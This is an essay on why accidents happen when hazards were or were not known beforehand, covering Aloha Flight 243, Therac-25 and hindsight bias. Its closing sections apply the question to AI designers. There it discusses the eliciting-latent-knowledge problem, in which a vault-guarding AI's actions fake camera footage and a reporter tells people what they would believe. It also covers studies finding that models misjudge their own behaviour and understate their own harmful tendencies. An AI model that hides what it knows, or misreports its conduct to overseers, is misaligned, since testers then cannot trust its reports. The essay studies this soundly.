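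One of Downer's examples is a near miss. In the late 1990s, a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn farm waste into alcohol, leaving a sludge that farmers could use as fertilizer. According to Downer, the US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests used sterile soil, which made sense for an agency whose methods suited chemicals better than living things. Researchers in Oregon added the sludge to live soil with wheat growing in it, and the wheat died within two weeks. The altered bacterium had interacted with microbes that sterile soil lacks. How close this came to a disaster is disputed, and the lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials.

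Some epistemic accidents can be avoided, although Downer calls them unavoidable. In the wheat case, somebody found the hazard by making a different choice about the soil. But testers will probably always miss some hazards of this kind, because they cannot try every choice and do not know which one matters.

Downer also says that no example is needed to show that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain. Strictly, this does not follow, because the false beliefs that cause accidents might all be careless ones. The argument establishes that a well-founded belief could cause an accident, but a real case is needed to show that this has happened. The case Downer examines most closely is Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

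### The roof of a Boeing 737

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore off. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with the first-class passengers still strapped into their seats in the open air.

Boeing had designed the 737 to prevent this. Strips called tear straps divided the aluminum skin into panels 10 inches square. If a crack ran through one panel, a strap was supposed to turn it aside, so that a flap of skin would fold open and the cabin would lose pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. Like the flow limiter on the hospital pump, the straps were meant to work whatever caused the fault, but they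 would do so only if Boeing was right about how cracks spread.

To test this, Boeing engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized piece of fuselage. The holes were shorter than 40 inches, and the skin flapped open as planned. The engineers also tested for fatigue, the gradual weakening of metal under repeated stress, by pressurizing and depressurizing half a fuselage section 150,000 times. No major cracks appeared. An aircraft goes through this cycle about once per flight, so the test represented twice the number of flights Boeing had designed the 737 to make. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, about 60% of the number in the test.

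Aloha's aircraft and Boeing's test section differed in how well their glue had bonded. On early 737s, neighboring sheets of skin overlapped by about three inches, and Boeing fastened these lap joints with adhesive and three rows of rivets. The adhesive was supposed to carry the load. It had to stay on dry ice until shortly before use, and it often bonded poorly because it had cured too early or collected condensation. Where the bond failed, moisture got in and corroded the metal, and the rivets had to carry the load instead. Small fatigue cracks then grew from one rivet hole after another. Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old and had operated in warm, salty air, while Boeing's test section was new and stood in a dry laboratory. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suggested that the test section did not crack because its bonds were good.

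Engineers knew about multiple site damage, in which cracks form at several rivets. But they generally believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. On Flight 243, many small cracks along a line of rivets appear to have joined almost at once into a crack longer than the tear straps could handle. Neither of Boeing's tests could have shown this, because the blades cut through sound metal and the pressure test never produced small cracks that could join.

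### The one fact nobody had

The NTSB, by contrast, voted 4–1 to blame Aloha's maintenance for failing to find the damage, and also criticized the FAA and Boeing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. The NTSB had good grounds, because people had known most of the relevant facts for years.

| Fact | Who knew it before the accident |
|---|---|
| Lap joints could corrode | Boeing, from 1970 |
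| Joints that had come unglued would develop fatigue cracks | Boeing, which warned airlines by 1974 |
| Tear straps could come unglued too | Boeing and airlines, from reports that began in 1974 |
| The type of joint that failed could crack | Aloha, which had found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another of its 737s |
| Cracks could form at many rivets | Boeing, which found them in a fatigue test in October 1987 |
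| Such cracks could join suddenly and tear off the roof | Apparently no one |

Boeing stopped relying on the glue in new aircraft in 1972. In 1987 it urged airlines to inspect all the lap joints on the older ones, but the FAA required this for only one pair of joints, and not the one that failed on Flight 243. Five months before the accident, Boeing examined Aloha's fleet at the airline's request and found the most heavily used aircraft in poor condition. The FAA's inspector was refused access to the findings. A passenger boarding Flight 243 noticed a crack in the fuselage but did not tell the crew.

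Downer writes that the 737 fuselage performed as predicted in every test, including later tests on an old airframe. That is hard to reconcile with the cracks Boeing found in October 1987, unless he means different tests.

The last fact in the table is a better candidate for something nobody knew. The FAA lists the belief that tear straps would stop a crack among the assumptions that proved false, and adds that several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to support it. Still, someone who considered two other facts together might have begun to doubt the straps. A strap that has come unglued from the skin is unlikely to stop a crack in it, and in 1981 another 737 had broken up over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage.

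The FAA concludes that the joints' history of corrosion and cracking was "widely known", but that people did not fully understand what it implied. This closely fits step 2 on the five-step scale, where someone knew the design fact but not its danger, so Downer's main example belongs with Challenger. Only the narrower fact that the cracks could join so quickly belongs at step 5, which covers facts that no one knew.

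Aloha also didn't need that fact to prevent the accident, because its mechanics only had to find and repair cracks that Boeing had told them to look for. The inspector who found cracks in one of the aircraft's joints had received two hours of formal training in how to detect them. The airline had also divided its main structural inspection into 52 separate jobs, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once. The NTSB thought that pilots and mechanics had come to accept the signs of corrosion as normal, which Vaughan calls normalization of deviance.

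Downer is right, though, that the false belief was important. The fuselage skin was not on the list of parts that needed special inspections because Boeing assumed that a cracked skin would visibly flap open. Well-founded confidence in the tear straps made looking for cracks seem less urgent. Better maintenance would probably have saved the aircraft, but the people who planned the maintenance did not know how much the aircraft's safety depended on it.

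### Better and worse examples

Downer describes Flight 243 as an illustration and says his idea would still hold if someone showed that the accident had another explanation. But the idea would be less interesting if no accident fitted it.

The de Havilland Comet, an early British jet airliner, seems to fit better. One Comet broke up near Italy in January 1954, and investigators could not work out why. Another was lost in April. Investigators eventually learned from recovered wreckage that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows and cracked the metal. Pressure tests had not revealed this because they differed from real flights in important ways. On Downer's account, nobody could have told the designers about the windows.

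The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan is a mixed case. A tsunami overwhelmed its flood defenses in 2011. Downer says the engineers based the defenses on the best seismology available when they designed the plant, but he accepts that the science may have advanced before the accident. If it did, the hazard began as an unknown unknown and became an unknown known, much like the risk of open-air explosions before Buncefield.

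Downer also counts the DC-10 cargo door failures as epistemic accidents. This seems wrong, because an epistemic accident results from a false belief held for good reasons, and Dan Applegate's memo shows that engineers at Convair held a true belief about the doors.

Companies have a motive to make the same error on purpose, and Downer concedes that they could use his category to escape blame, as others have used "black swan". He offers no simple rule for telling epistemic accidents from other accidents, which is especially hard because hindsight makes every accident look foreseeable. He notes that nobody punishes scientists when new evidence overturns their ideas about cancer. The Aloha case suggests that a company claiming an accident was epistemic should at least be able to name the false belief, produce the evidence that once supported it, and show that nobody had evidence against it.

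### Perrow's normal accidents

Downer developed his category by comparing it with an older one from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that some accidents are unavoidable. Perrow's opening example, according to a summary of Perrow (1984), *Normal Accidents*, is someone who misses a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside, a neighbor's car won't start and the buses are on strike. Each problem is trivial and normally has a way around it, but the person misses the interview because the problems interact.

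Perrow's best-known industrial case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Downer retells it, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cooling water. Someone had left the backup valves closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and a faulty indicator misled the operators about its position. Engineers already knew that valves stick and that lights fail, but they had not foreseen this combination. Perrow calls such accidents normal because he considers them inevitable in certain systems, not because they are common.

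The systems most at risk are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways that are hard to see. In a tightly coupled system, problems spread quickly, and people have little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a crisis in the sociology department does not disrupt the physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled.

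Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five properties.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict it? | No, because small failures can combine in too many ways | No, because engineers have good reasons for the false belief |
| Where is it most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Probably not in the same way | Probably, until engineers correct the belief |
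| Does it challenge engineering theory? | Rarely | Yes |
| What can engineers learn from it? | Little beyond the fact that such accidents happen | A specific fact that can prevent the next one |

The two men disagree about new materials. Perrow lists exotic materials among the things that make modern aircraft safer. Downer thinks a panel of new composite material is risky, even though it is neither complex nor tightly coupled, because engineers have had decades to learn how aluminum fails and have no such experience with the composite.

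They also disagree about accidents that start with the failure of a single part. Perrow thinks engineers can prevent these if they test and inspect carefully enough. Downer replies that careful engineers can still be wrong about the part. The Comet accidents support Downer's view, but Flight 243 supports it only weakly, because more careful inspection might well have prevented that accident.

This difference affects whether a group knew about a hazard. Suppose that a reactor's engineers between them know every way each part can fail and how all the parts connect. The dangerous combinations follow from what they know. In Halpern and Moses's logic, people know everything that follows from their information, so the group has distributed knowledge of the hazard. A normal accident can be an unknown known in this strict sense, even though no real group could check billions of combinations to find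 the one that matters. With the Comet, pooling everyone's knowledge would not have helped, even with unlimited time to think, because the fact about the windows did not follow from it.

More computing power could help testers with normal accidents, because a computer can search combinations of known failures far faster than a committee can. It would not correct a false belief about metal fatigue that the programmers had built into the simulation. Correcting that belief would require tests on the metal itself.

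### Why airliners rarely crash

If tests are so unreliable, airliners should crash far more often than they do. The FAA requires each critical system to run for an average of more than a billion hours between failures. Nobody could show this by testing alone, because a single system would have to run for over 114,000 years.

Engineers get around the problem in their calculations by using backups. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a certain period, two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided that the failures are independent. Often they are not. For example, birds fly in flocks, so when a bird hits one engine, another bird may hit the other engine. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) tries to explain why the service records of most airliners still roughly match the official predictions.

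Downer argues that regulators judge a new airliner's reliability by how similar aircraft have performed, rather than by predicting it from tests, and check that the changes are unlikely to make things worse. This works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. Computerized flight controls and composite materials were both expected to make aircraft lighter and reduce fuel bills, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Airlines also fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, which reveals problems too rare to show up in tests. Investigators find the causes, engineers correct them, and the corrections stay useful because the next design is much like the last, as with the oval windows that airliners have because of the Comet.

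Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as evidence of what happens when designers depart from this tradition. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 of the aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with about 232 million by the Boeing 737 in the same period. One crash is thin but useful evidence. Downer cites an estimate that a traveler would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of roughly one in ten million per flight. If Concorde had been that safe, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 1 in 200.

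Departure from tradition is harder to measure. Slayton and Spinardi found in 2016 that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer takes this as a sign of how cautious the industry is. But he admits that innovativeness has no objective measure, which leaves room for a circular argument in which a new design could be judged radical because it crashed or modest because it did not. His claim would be stronger if someone rated designs for novelty before they entered service and then compared their safety records.

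Other scholars doubt that the underlying philosophy matters much to engineers. Walter Vincenti, who wrote on engineering knowledge, argued that engineers want useful designs and rarely share philosophers' worries about truth. The historian Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer agrees, but says that "most of the time" is not good enough for a reactor or an airliner. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he explains this as a "march of nines". A system that works 99.99% of the time fails about once in 10,000 hours. To reach 99.999%, engineers have to anticipate conditions that might arise only once in 100,000 hours, and for each further nine they have to anticipate conditions ten times rarer. A small error in a theory may never matter in a toaster, but it probably will over a billion hours of operation.

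Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024) develops these ideas and extends them to other technologies whose failure society could not tolerate, such as deep-sea drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence systems. He now prefers the term "rational accidents", partly because the false beliefs that lead to them are rational and partly because it is rational to expect such accidents.

Downer worries most about nuclear reactors. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, and they differed from one another much more than airliners do. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts elsewhere argued that their own plants were too different for the accidents to be relevant. Downer points out that, if so, other reactors' years of safe operation are not relevant to those plants either. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models in a way that aviation regulators only appear to.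 Regulators of a design that an AI had trained or evolved would be in the same position if no similar designs were in service.

Downer thinks some failures of advanced machines are avoidable errors rather than epistemic accidents. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff, apparently because someone had not fitted the bolts. Downer calls this an avoidable error, as he does the design faults behind the two 737 MAX crashes. Both worry him because manufacturers learned to make airliners reliable through expensive habits that no regulator can fully enforce, such as turning down a promising innovation or spending years on the cause of a single crash. He thinks a company that forgets to fit bolts is unlikely to be keeping up those habits.

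## How often someone already knew, and what hindsight does to the count

The accidents that Vaughan and Downer studied show that either kind of ignorance can end in disaster, but they don't show which kind is more common. To find out, someone would have to go through a list of accidents collected for another reason and check whether anyone had known of each hazard beforehand. Such counts seem to be rare. Two American studies more than twenty years old come close, one of chemical accidents and one of spacecraft.

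### 167 chemical accidents

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) found that over 90% of the 167 serious accidents it covered involved hazards documented in literature that the industry could consult. In each accident, which took place in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of the accidents killed a total of 108 people. The Board gathered the cases from databases, journals, news reports and other sources.

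A hazard that someone had already published was an unknown known, even if nobody at the plant had read about it (step 4 on the five-step scale). So when a hazard is described as "documented", we still know little about what people at the plant knew. BP Amoco did not know that a plastic it made in Augusta, Georgia, could keep reacting and giving off gas inside a waste vessel. In March 2001 hardened plastic blocked the vents, the pressure rose, and three people died when workers tried to open the vessel.

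Checking the literature is often manageable. A plant with 30 chemicals has 435 pairs to look up, and seven of the nine companies that answered the Board's survey used charts of which chemicals react dangerously together. But a chart would not have saved the truck driver who died at the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan in 1999, because the night supervisor didn't know what the truck was carrying. The supervisor had only ever received what the staff called "pickle acid" on that shift, and sent the truck, which held sodium hydrosulfide, to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals produced a poisonous gas.

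The 90% figure is also somewhat doubtful. The Board could not identify the type of reactive hazard in 19% of the accidents, so it is unclear how the Board established that over 90% of the hazards were documented. The Board also doesn't say in its summary how many of the documents predated the accidents.

For 37 of the accidents, the Board had some information about causes. These are the most relevant ones. An accident could have several causes.

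| Cause | Accidents | Share of the 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate procedures for storing or handling chemicals | 17 | 46% |
| Inadequate evaluation of the hazard | 16 | 43% |
| Inadequate identification of the hazard | 9 | 24% |
| Poor communication of hazards within the company | 5 | 14% |
| Previously unknown hazard | 1 | 3% |

Only one of the 37 accidents involved an unknown hazard, which suggests that such hazards are uncommon in this industry, though not necessarily as rare as 3%. Even if the 37 were a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 14%, and the sample was not random because it included only accidents whose causes someone had written down.

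Poor communication is less common in the table than the work of Turner and Vaughan might suggest. Inadequate evaluation is three times as common, and in several of those cases people knew of the hazard but not how severe it could be, as with NASA's engineers and the O-rings. In 1999, an explosion killed five people while Concept Sciences was making its first full-scale batch of hydroxylamine, which can explode when highly concentrated. According to the Board, the hazard was known, but the company had not evaluated it properly or accounted for it enough in the plant's design and instructions.

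The Board probably undercounted communication failures, since a short accident summary is more likely to mention a missing procedure than a conversation that never took place. The table also has no row for communication between companies. One company that the Board visited had a database of over 60,000 test results on reactive chemicals. Companies typically did not share such results, citing legal liability, trade secrets and the expertise needed to interpret the data. A hazard missing from the literature could therefore have been in a competitor's files, like the report on the pump's seal.

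### Surprises on spacecraft

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory file a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if it turns out to be working correctly. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, analyzed 463 such reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers. They also analyzed nearly 200 reports that the projects had ranked as critical, from seven spacecraft already in flight, including Mars Polar Lander.

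They looked for two kinds of cases in the reports. In one, engineers discovered a new requirement, something the system had to do that nobody had specified. In the other, the software worked correctly and the testers or operators had misunderstood it.

| What the engineers found | What they did about it | In testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement | Changed the software | 46 | 11 |
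| New requirement | Changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | Improved the documentation | 5 | 1 |
| Misunderstanding | Changed nothing | 26 | 4 |

In testing, there were 49 new requirements (46 + 3) and 31 misunderstandings (5 + 26), so new requirements made up 61% of the 80 cases. In flight, there were 18 new requirements (11 + 7) and 5 misunderstandings (1 + 4), so new requirements made up 78% of the 23 cases. An earlier version of the study, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, counted two more misunderstandings in flight, which would lower that share to 72%. The difference between testing and flight means little, because the flight reports included only critical problems and, with 23 cases, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

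The misunderstandings are unknown knowns. On one spacecraft, the command "deploy" closed the cover of an instrument and "stow" opened it. This confused people who used the words in their ordinary sense, but whoever named the commands could easily have explained them. In another case, a tester expected a switched-off unit to reject commands. The unit instead carried them out when it restarted, as its specification required.

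The new requirements are much harder to classify, because "new" means only that a requirement was missing from the project's specification. Debris once blinded a spacecraft so that it could not easily determine its position, and perhaps nobody had foreseen this. But when sending two streams of data at once caused a problem, the engineers added a rule that only one could be sent at a time. Whoever built that part of the system might have found the rule obvious and never been asked about it. Lutz and Mikulski mention that one report called its finding a "rediscovery".

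*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, a companion study of the critical flight reports, found that the most common remedy was a change to documents or procedures, in 31% of cases. This suggests that operators often lacked information, but it does not show whether anyone else had it, because people can also write a procedure about something they have just learned. Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 defect reports from a software product already on sale and found that about half involved requirements, most often missing ones. They also did not establish whether anyone had known of the missing requirements.

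Only 3% of the chemical accidents with known causes involved an unknown hazard, while in the spacecraft study 78% of the misunderstood or unspecified behavior in flight was "new". Part of the gap may be real. Chemical plants mostly handle substances that other plants have handled before, while many spacecraft are nearly one of a kind, and Downer expects more unknown hazards in innovative designs.

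But the studies also used very different standards, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often nobody knew. The Chemical Safety Board asked whether a hazard was in the world's literature, and it would have found many more unknown hazards if it had counted only what was in each plant's own files. Lutz and Mikulski asked whether a requirement was in one project's documents, and they would probably have found fewer new requirements if they had interviewed every engineer who had worked on similar spacecraft.

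### Why inquiries find warnings

Anyone who counts known hazards after an accident also knows which hazard to look for. An investigator can look up the two chemicals that exploded, while the plant's managers would have had to check every combination of chemicals on the site.

With this advantage, an inquiry that has access to every file will nearly always find a warning. Suppose any given part at a company has a 20% chance each year of being the subject of a worried memo, whether or not the part is dangerous. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such memo is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Whichever part fails, the inquiry will very probably find that someone had worried about it, even though the memos were unrelated to the actual danger.

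The memo will also seem clearer than it did when it was written because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this experimentally in a 1975 paper, later reprinted in a medical journal (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Students read a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell some students how the war ended. He told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, and varied which one.

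Students who had not been given an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%. Those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several stories. In every one, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, an investigator who knows which part failed may pick out one memo from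 a thousand and wonder how anyone could have missed it.

Trying to ignore the outcome did not help much. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average effect was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, it was 8.7 points. Guessing those answers is close to an investigator's task of judging what an engineer should have seen.

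Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect (an average of 0.60 standard deviations). In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect (0.12) when they combined all their comparisons. The other failure may be the same experiment, because the two summaries are almost identically worded. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, which reports an experiment with a different design, found a gap of 11 points, about the same as Fischhoff's. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the task.

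Students reading a short passage also differ from investigators with months to study an accident. Still, safety experts have often named hindsight bias as an obstacle to good accident investigations, according to *Complexity in simulation-based education*.

Hindsight bias affects some of an inquiry's findings more than others. A dated report that a polymer swells in a solvent shows that someone knew this, whatever happened later. Hindsight has more effect on judgments about whether anyone understood the danger and whether the testers should have found the report. It is therefore more likely to blur the distinction between step 1 (someone understood the hazard) and step 2 (someone knew only the design fact) than the distinction between known and unknown.

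A good way to correct for hindsight is to ask how many similar warnings were false. In the invented company, if there are 1,000 parts and one fails, about 893 parts have a memo on file warning about them, and nearly all of those memos were false alarms. Roger Boisjoly's "catastrophe" memo about the O-rings was similarly weak evidence, because NASA used the word for hundreds of other parts. Dan Applegate's memo about the DC-10 cargo door was much stronger evidence, because it was about one specific failure that had just nearly brought down an aircraft.

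Even so, a high rate of false alarms doesn't always excuse people for ignoring them. If each of the 893 memos took a day to check, one engineer would need about four years to check them all. That would be far too much work for a toaster, but very little for an airliner.

Inquiries can also miss what people knew. Engineers do not write down every worry, and someone who fears blame may destroy a memo or deny having read it. If a count also included similar systems that had not failed, engineers could judge the warnings about each without knowing which systems had failed, like the students whom Fischhoff did not tell how the war ended.

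### The Therac-25

Whether someone already knew about a hazard can depend a lot on what counts as the hazard, as the Therac-25 accidents show. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. It gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *Medical Devices*.

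*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and quickly changed the entry to "e". The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been too low. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she resumed the treatment. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later.

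The fault was a timing error. One part of the program set up the beam, and another moved a turntable into the right position for X-rays or electrons. If the operator corrected the entry at the wrong moment, the beam stayed set for X-rays while the turntable moved to the position for electrons. The program apparently never checked that the two matched.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put the machine back into service, and on April 11 it fatally overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. It occurred only when someone edited the entry very fast, so Hager needed practice to reproduce it reliably.

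Nobody seems to have identified the fault before then. A tester who questioned everyone at AECL in 1984 would probably not have learned about it, so it counts as an unknown unknown. The main reason to doubt this is that AECL had found problems with the "cursor up" key at two clinics in 1985 and believed it had fixed them. The Tyler operator had used the same key to correct her entry, but Leveson and Turner say there is no way to determine whether the problems were related. *Medical Devices* also says that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software.

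An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it, and then the problem stopped for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found by experiment that certain ways of editing the entries blew the fuses. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

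Fuses blow for many reasons, and hardly any of those reasons would kill a patient on another machine, so the blown fuses look like a warning only in hindsight. But the people who designed the Therac-25 knew about the missing protection. AECL had reused software from the Therac-20, and they decided to rely largely on that software for safety instead of on independent circuits. A tester who asked what would protect a patient from a software error would have learned that it was mostly more software, and could have seen the danger without knowing about the timing fault.

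By the time of the Tyler accidents, AECL also had evidence that patients had been harmed. Hager said that AECL's staff told him they knew of no overdoses, but Leveson and Turner think the company must have known of one in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unexplained skin injury, AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's staff had also read AECL's claim that recent modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The earlier overdoses were an unknown known for the hospitals, which would have had a direct reason to stop using the machine if anyone had told them.

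Whether people knew of the Therac-25's hazard depends on how narrowly we describe it. Apparently nobody knew that fast editing could leave the beam and the turntable in different modes, but AECL's designers had enough information to see that a software error could deliver a lethal dose. Before Aloha Flight 243, people knew that the joints could crack but apparently not that the cracks could join so suddenly. Almost every accident involves some detail that nobody knew, yet would count as foreseeable if described vaguely enough.

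A sensible compromise is to describe the hazard just precisely enough that a tester would know what to do. "Machines can fail" is too vague for that. In the Therac-25, only software kept the full beam away from the patient. AECL could have known this from the start, and it would have justified adding an independent circuit. Described this way, the hazard was an unknown known for the hospitals, even though the particular fault was not.

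Adding a backup circuit helps only if it is independent of the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A tester who learns that a machine has a hardware backup therefore still has to find out what controls that backup.

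## What an AI designer may know that people do not

In 1984 a tester could have asked the Therac-25's designers what would protect a patient from a software error. An engineer who knows about a fault can usually describe it. If an AI had designed the machine, the tester could have asked the AI the same question but would have had less reason to trust the answer, because an AI model's answer may leave out information that affects its work.

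### Three tests of what a model knows

Suppose that a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, designed the hospital pump and chose its seal, and that the text it learned from included the supplier's report on the polymer. The model passes the *use test* if the report's information affects what it does, for instance if it avoids that polymer in pumps that run for more than a month. It passes the *report test* if it mentions the swelling when a tester asks about the seal. It passes the *reading test* if someone can find the information from outside, such as by analyzing the model's internal calculations.

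These tests can disagree. A model might avoid the polymer in long-running pumps but, when asked why, mention only the price. Or it might correctly answer a direct question about the polymer and still put it in the pump, because nothing in the design task prompted it to consider the question. This second case would be an AI version of step 2 on the five-step scale. An outside method might also find information that has no effect on anything the model does.

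The search that defines an unknown known can treat a model as someone to question (the report test) or as a record to read (the reading test). The hard case is a model that uses the information but fails both tests. It seems best to call this an unknown known too, because the definition already assumes an unrealistically thorough search. Halpern and Moses's logic supports this, since in it a machine knows whatever its internal state guarantees to be true, whether or not the machine can express it. In practice, though, the testers would be no better off than if nobody had known.

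### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, meaning what it can use but does not mention. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. The AI's predictor takes camera footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve.

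Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it. The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if it takes the tampering into account, so it passes the use test. But its only output is a video of a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's calculations into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead predicts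 what a person would believe after watching the footage.

| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails, in plain view | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond, in plain view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

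People cannot supply the right answer for the last row, so training includes only cases like the first two rows, and nothing in those cases favors the translator over the simulator. If people sometimes label an example wrongly, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The same thing could happen with the pump. Engineers could train a model to answer questions about seals they had already studied. If it learned to report what an engineer would believe, its answers would be right for every familiar polymer but wrong where the model had information that people lacked, so it would report that the swelling polymer was safe.

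A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's internal state, but rewarding reporters whose answers change with that state would not necessarily make them more honest. In a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that would fit the footage. Its answers vary a great deal without being any more honest.

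These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and they found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones. Finding out how accurate models' reports are takes experiments.

### Models that describe their own behavior

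Some results are encouraging. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, to prefer risky choices. When asked how it tended to choose between two lotteries, one model answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Nobody had trained these models to describe themselves. In later work, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly selected weights to the features of a choice. The models could report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

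If an AI had written a pump's software, a tester who asked it whether the code was secure might get a useful warning. But the most thorough recent study is much less encouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, across a range of academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

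Overall, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behavior was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact questions from the evaluation. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general", made with the same questions, scored 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.35. The predictions seem to have reflected a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge of the particular model.

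Similarity between models does not explain this, because in some evaluations nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Models also predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differed. Betley and colleagues' models had to describe one strong tendency that fine-tuning had just given them, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict under which conditions they would misbehave more. The second task is harder, and few people could say whether they give in more easily about law than about physics. But a tester usually needs the second kind of answer. It is much more useful to know that a pump's valve sticks after forty days than that the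 pump may have faults.

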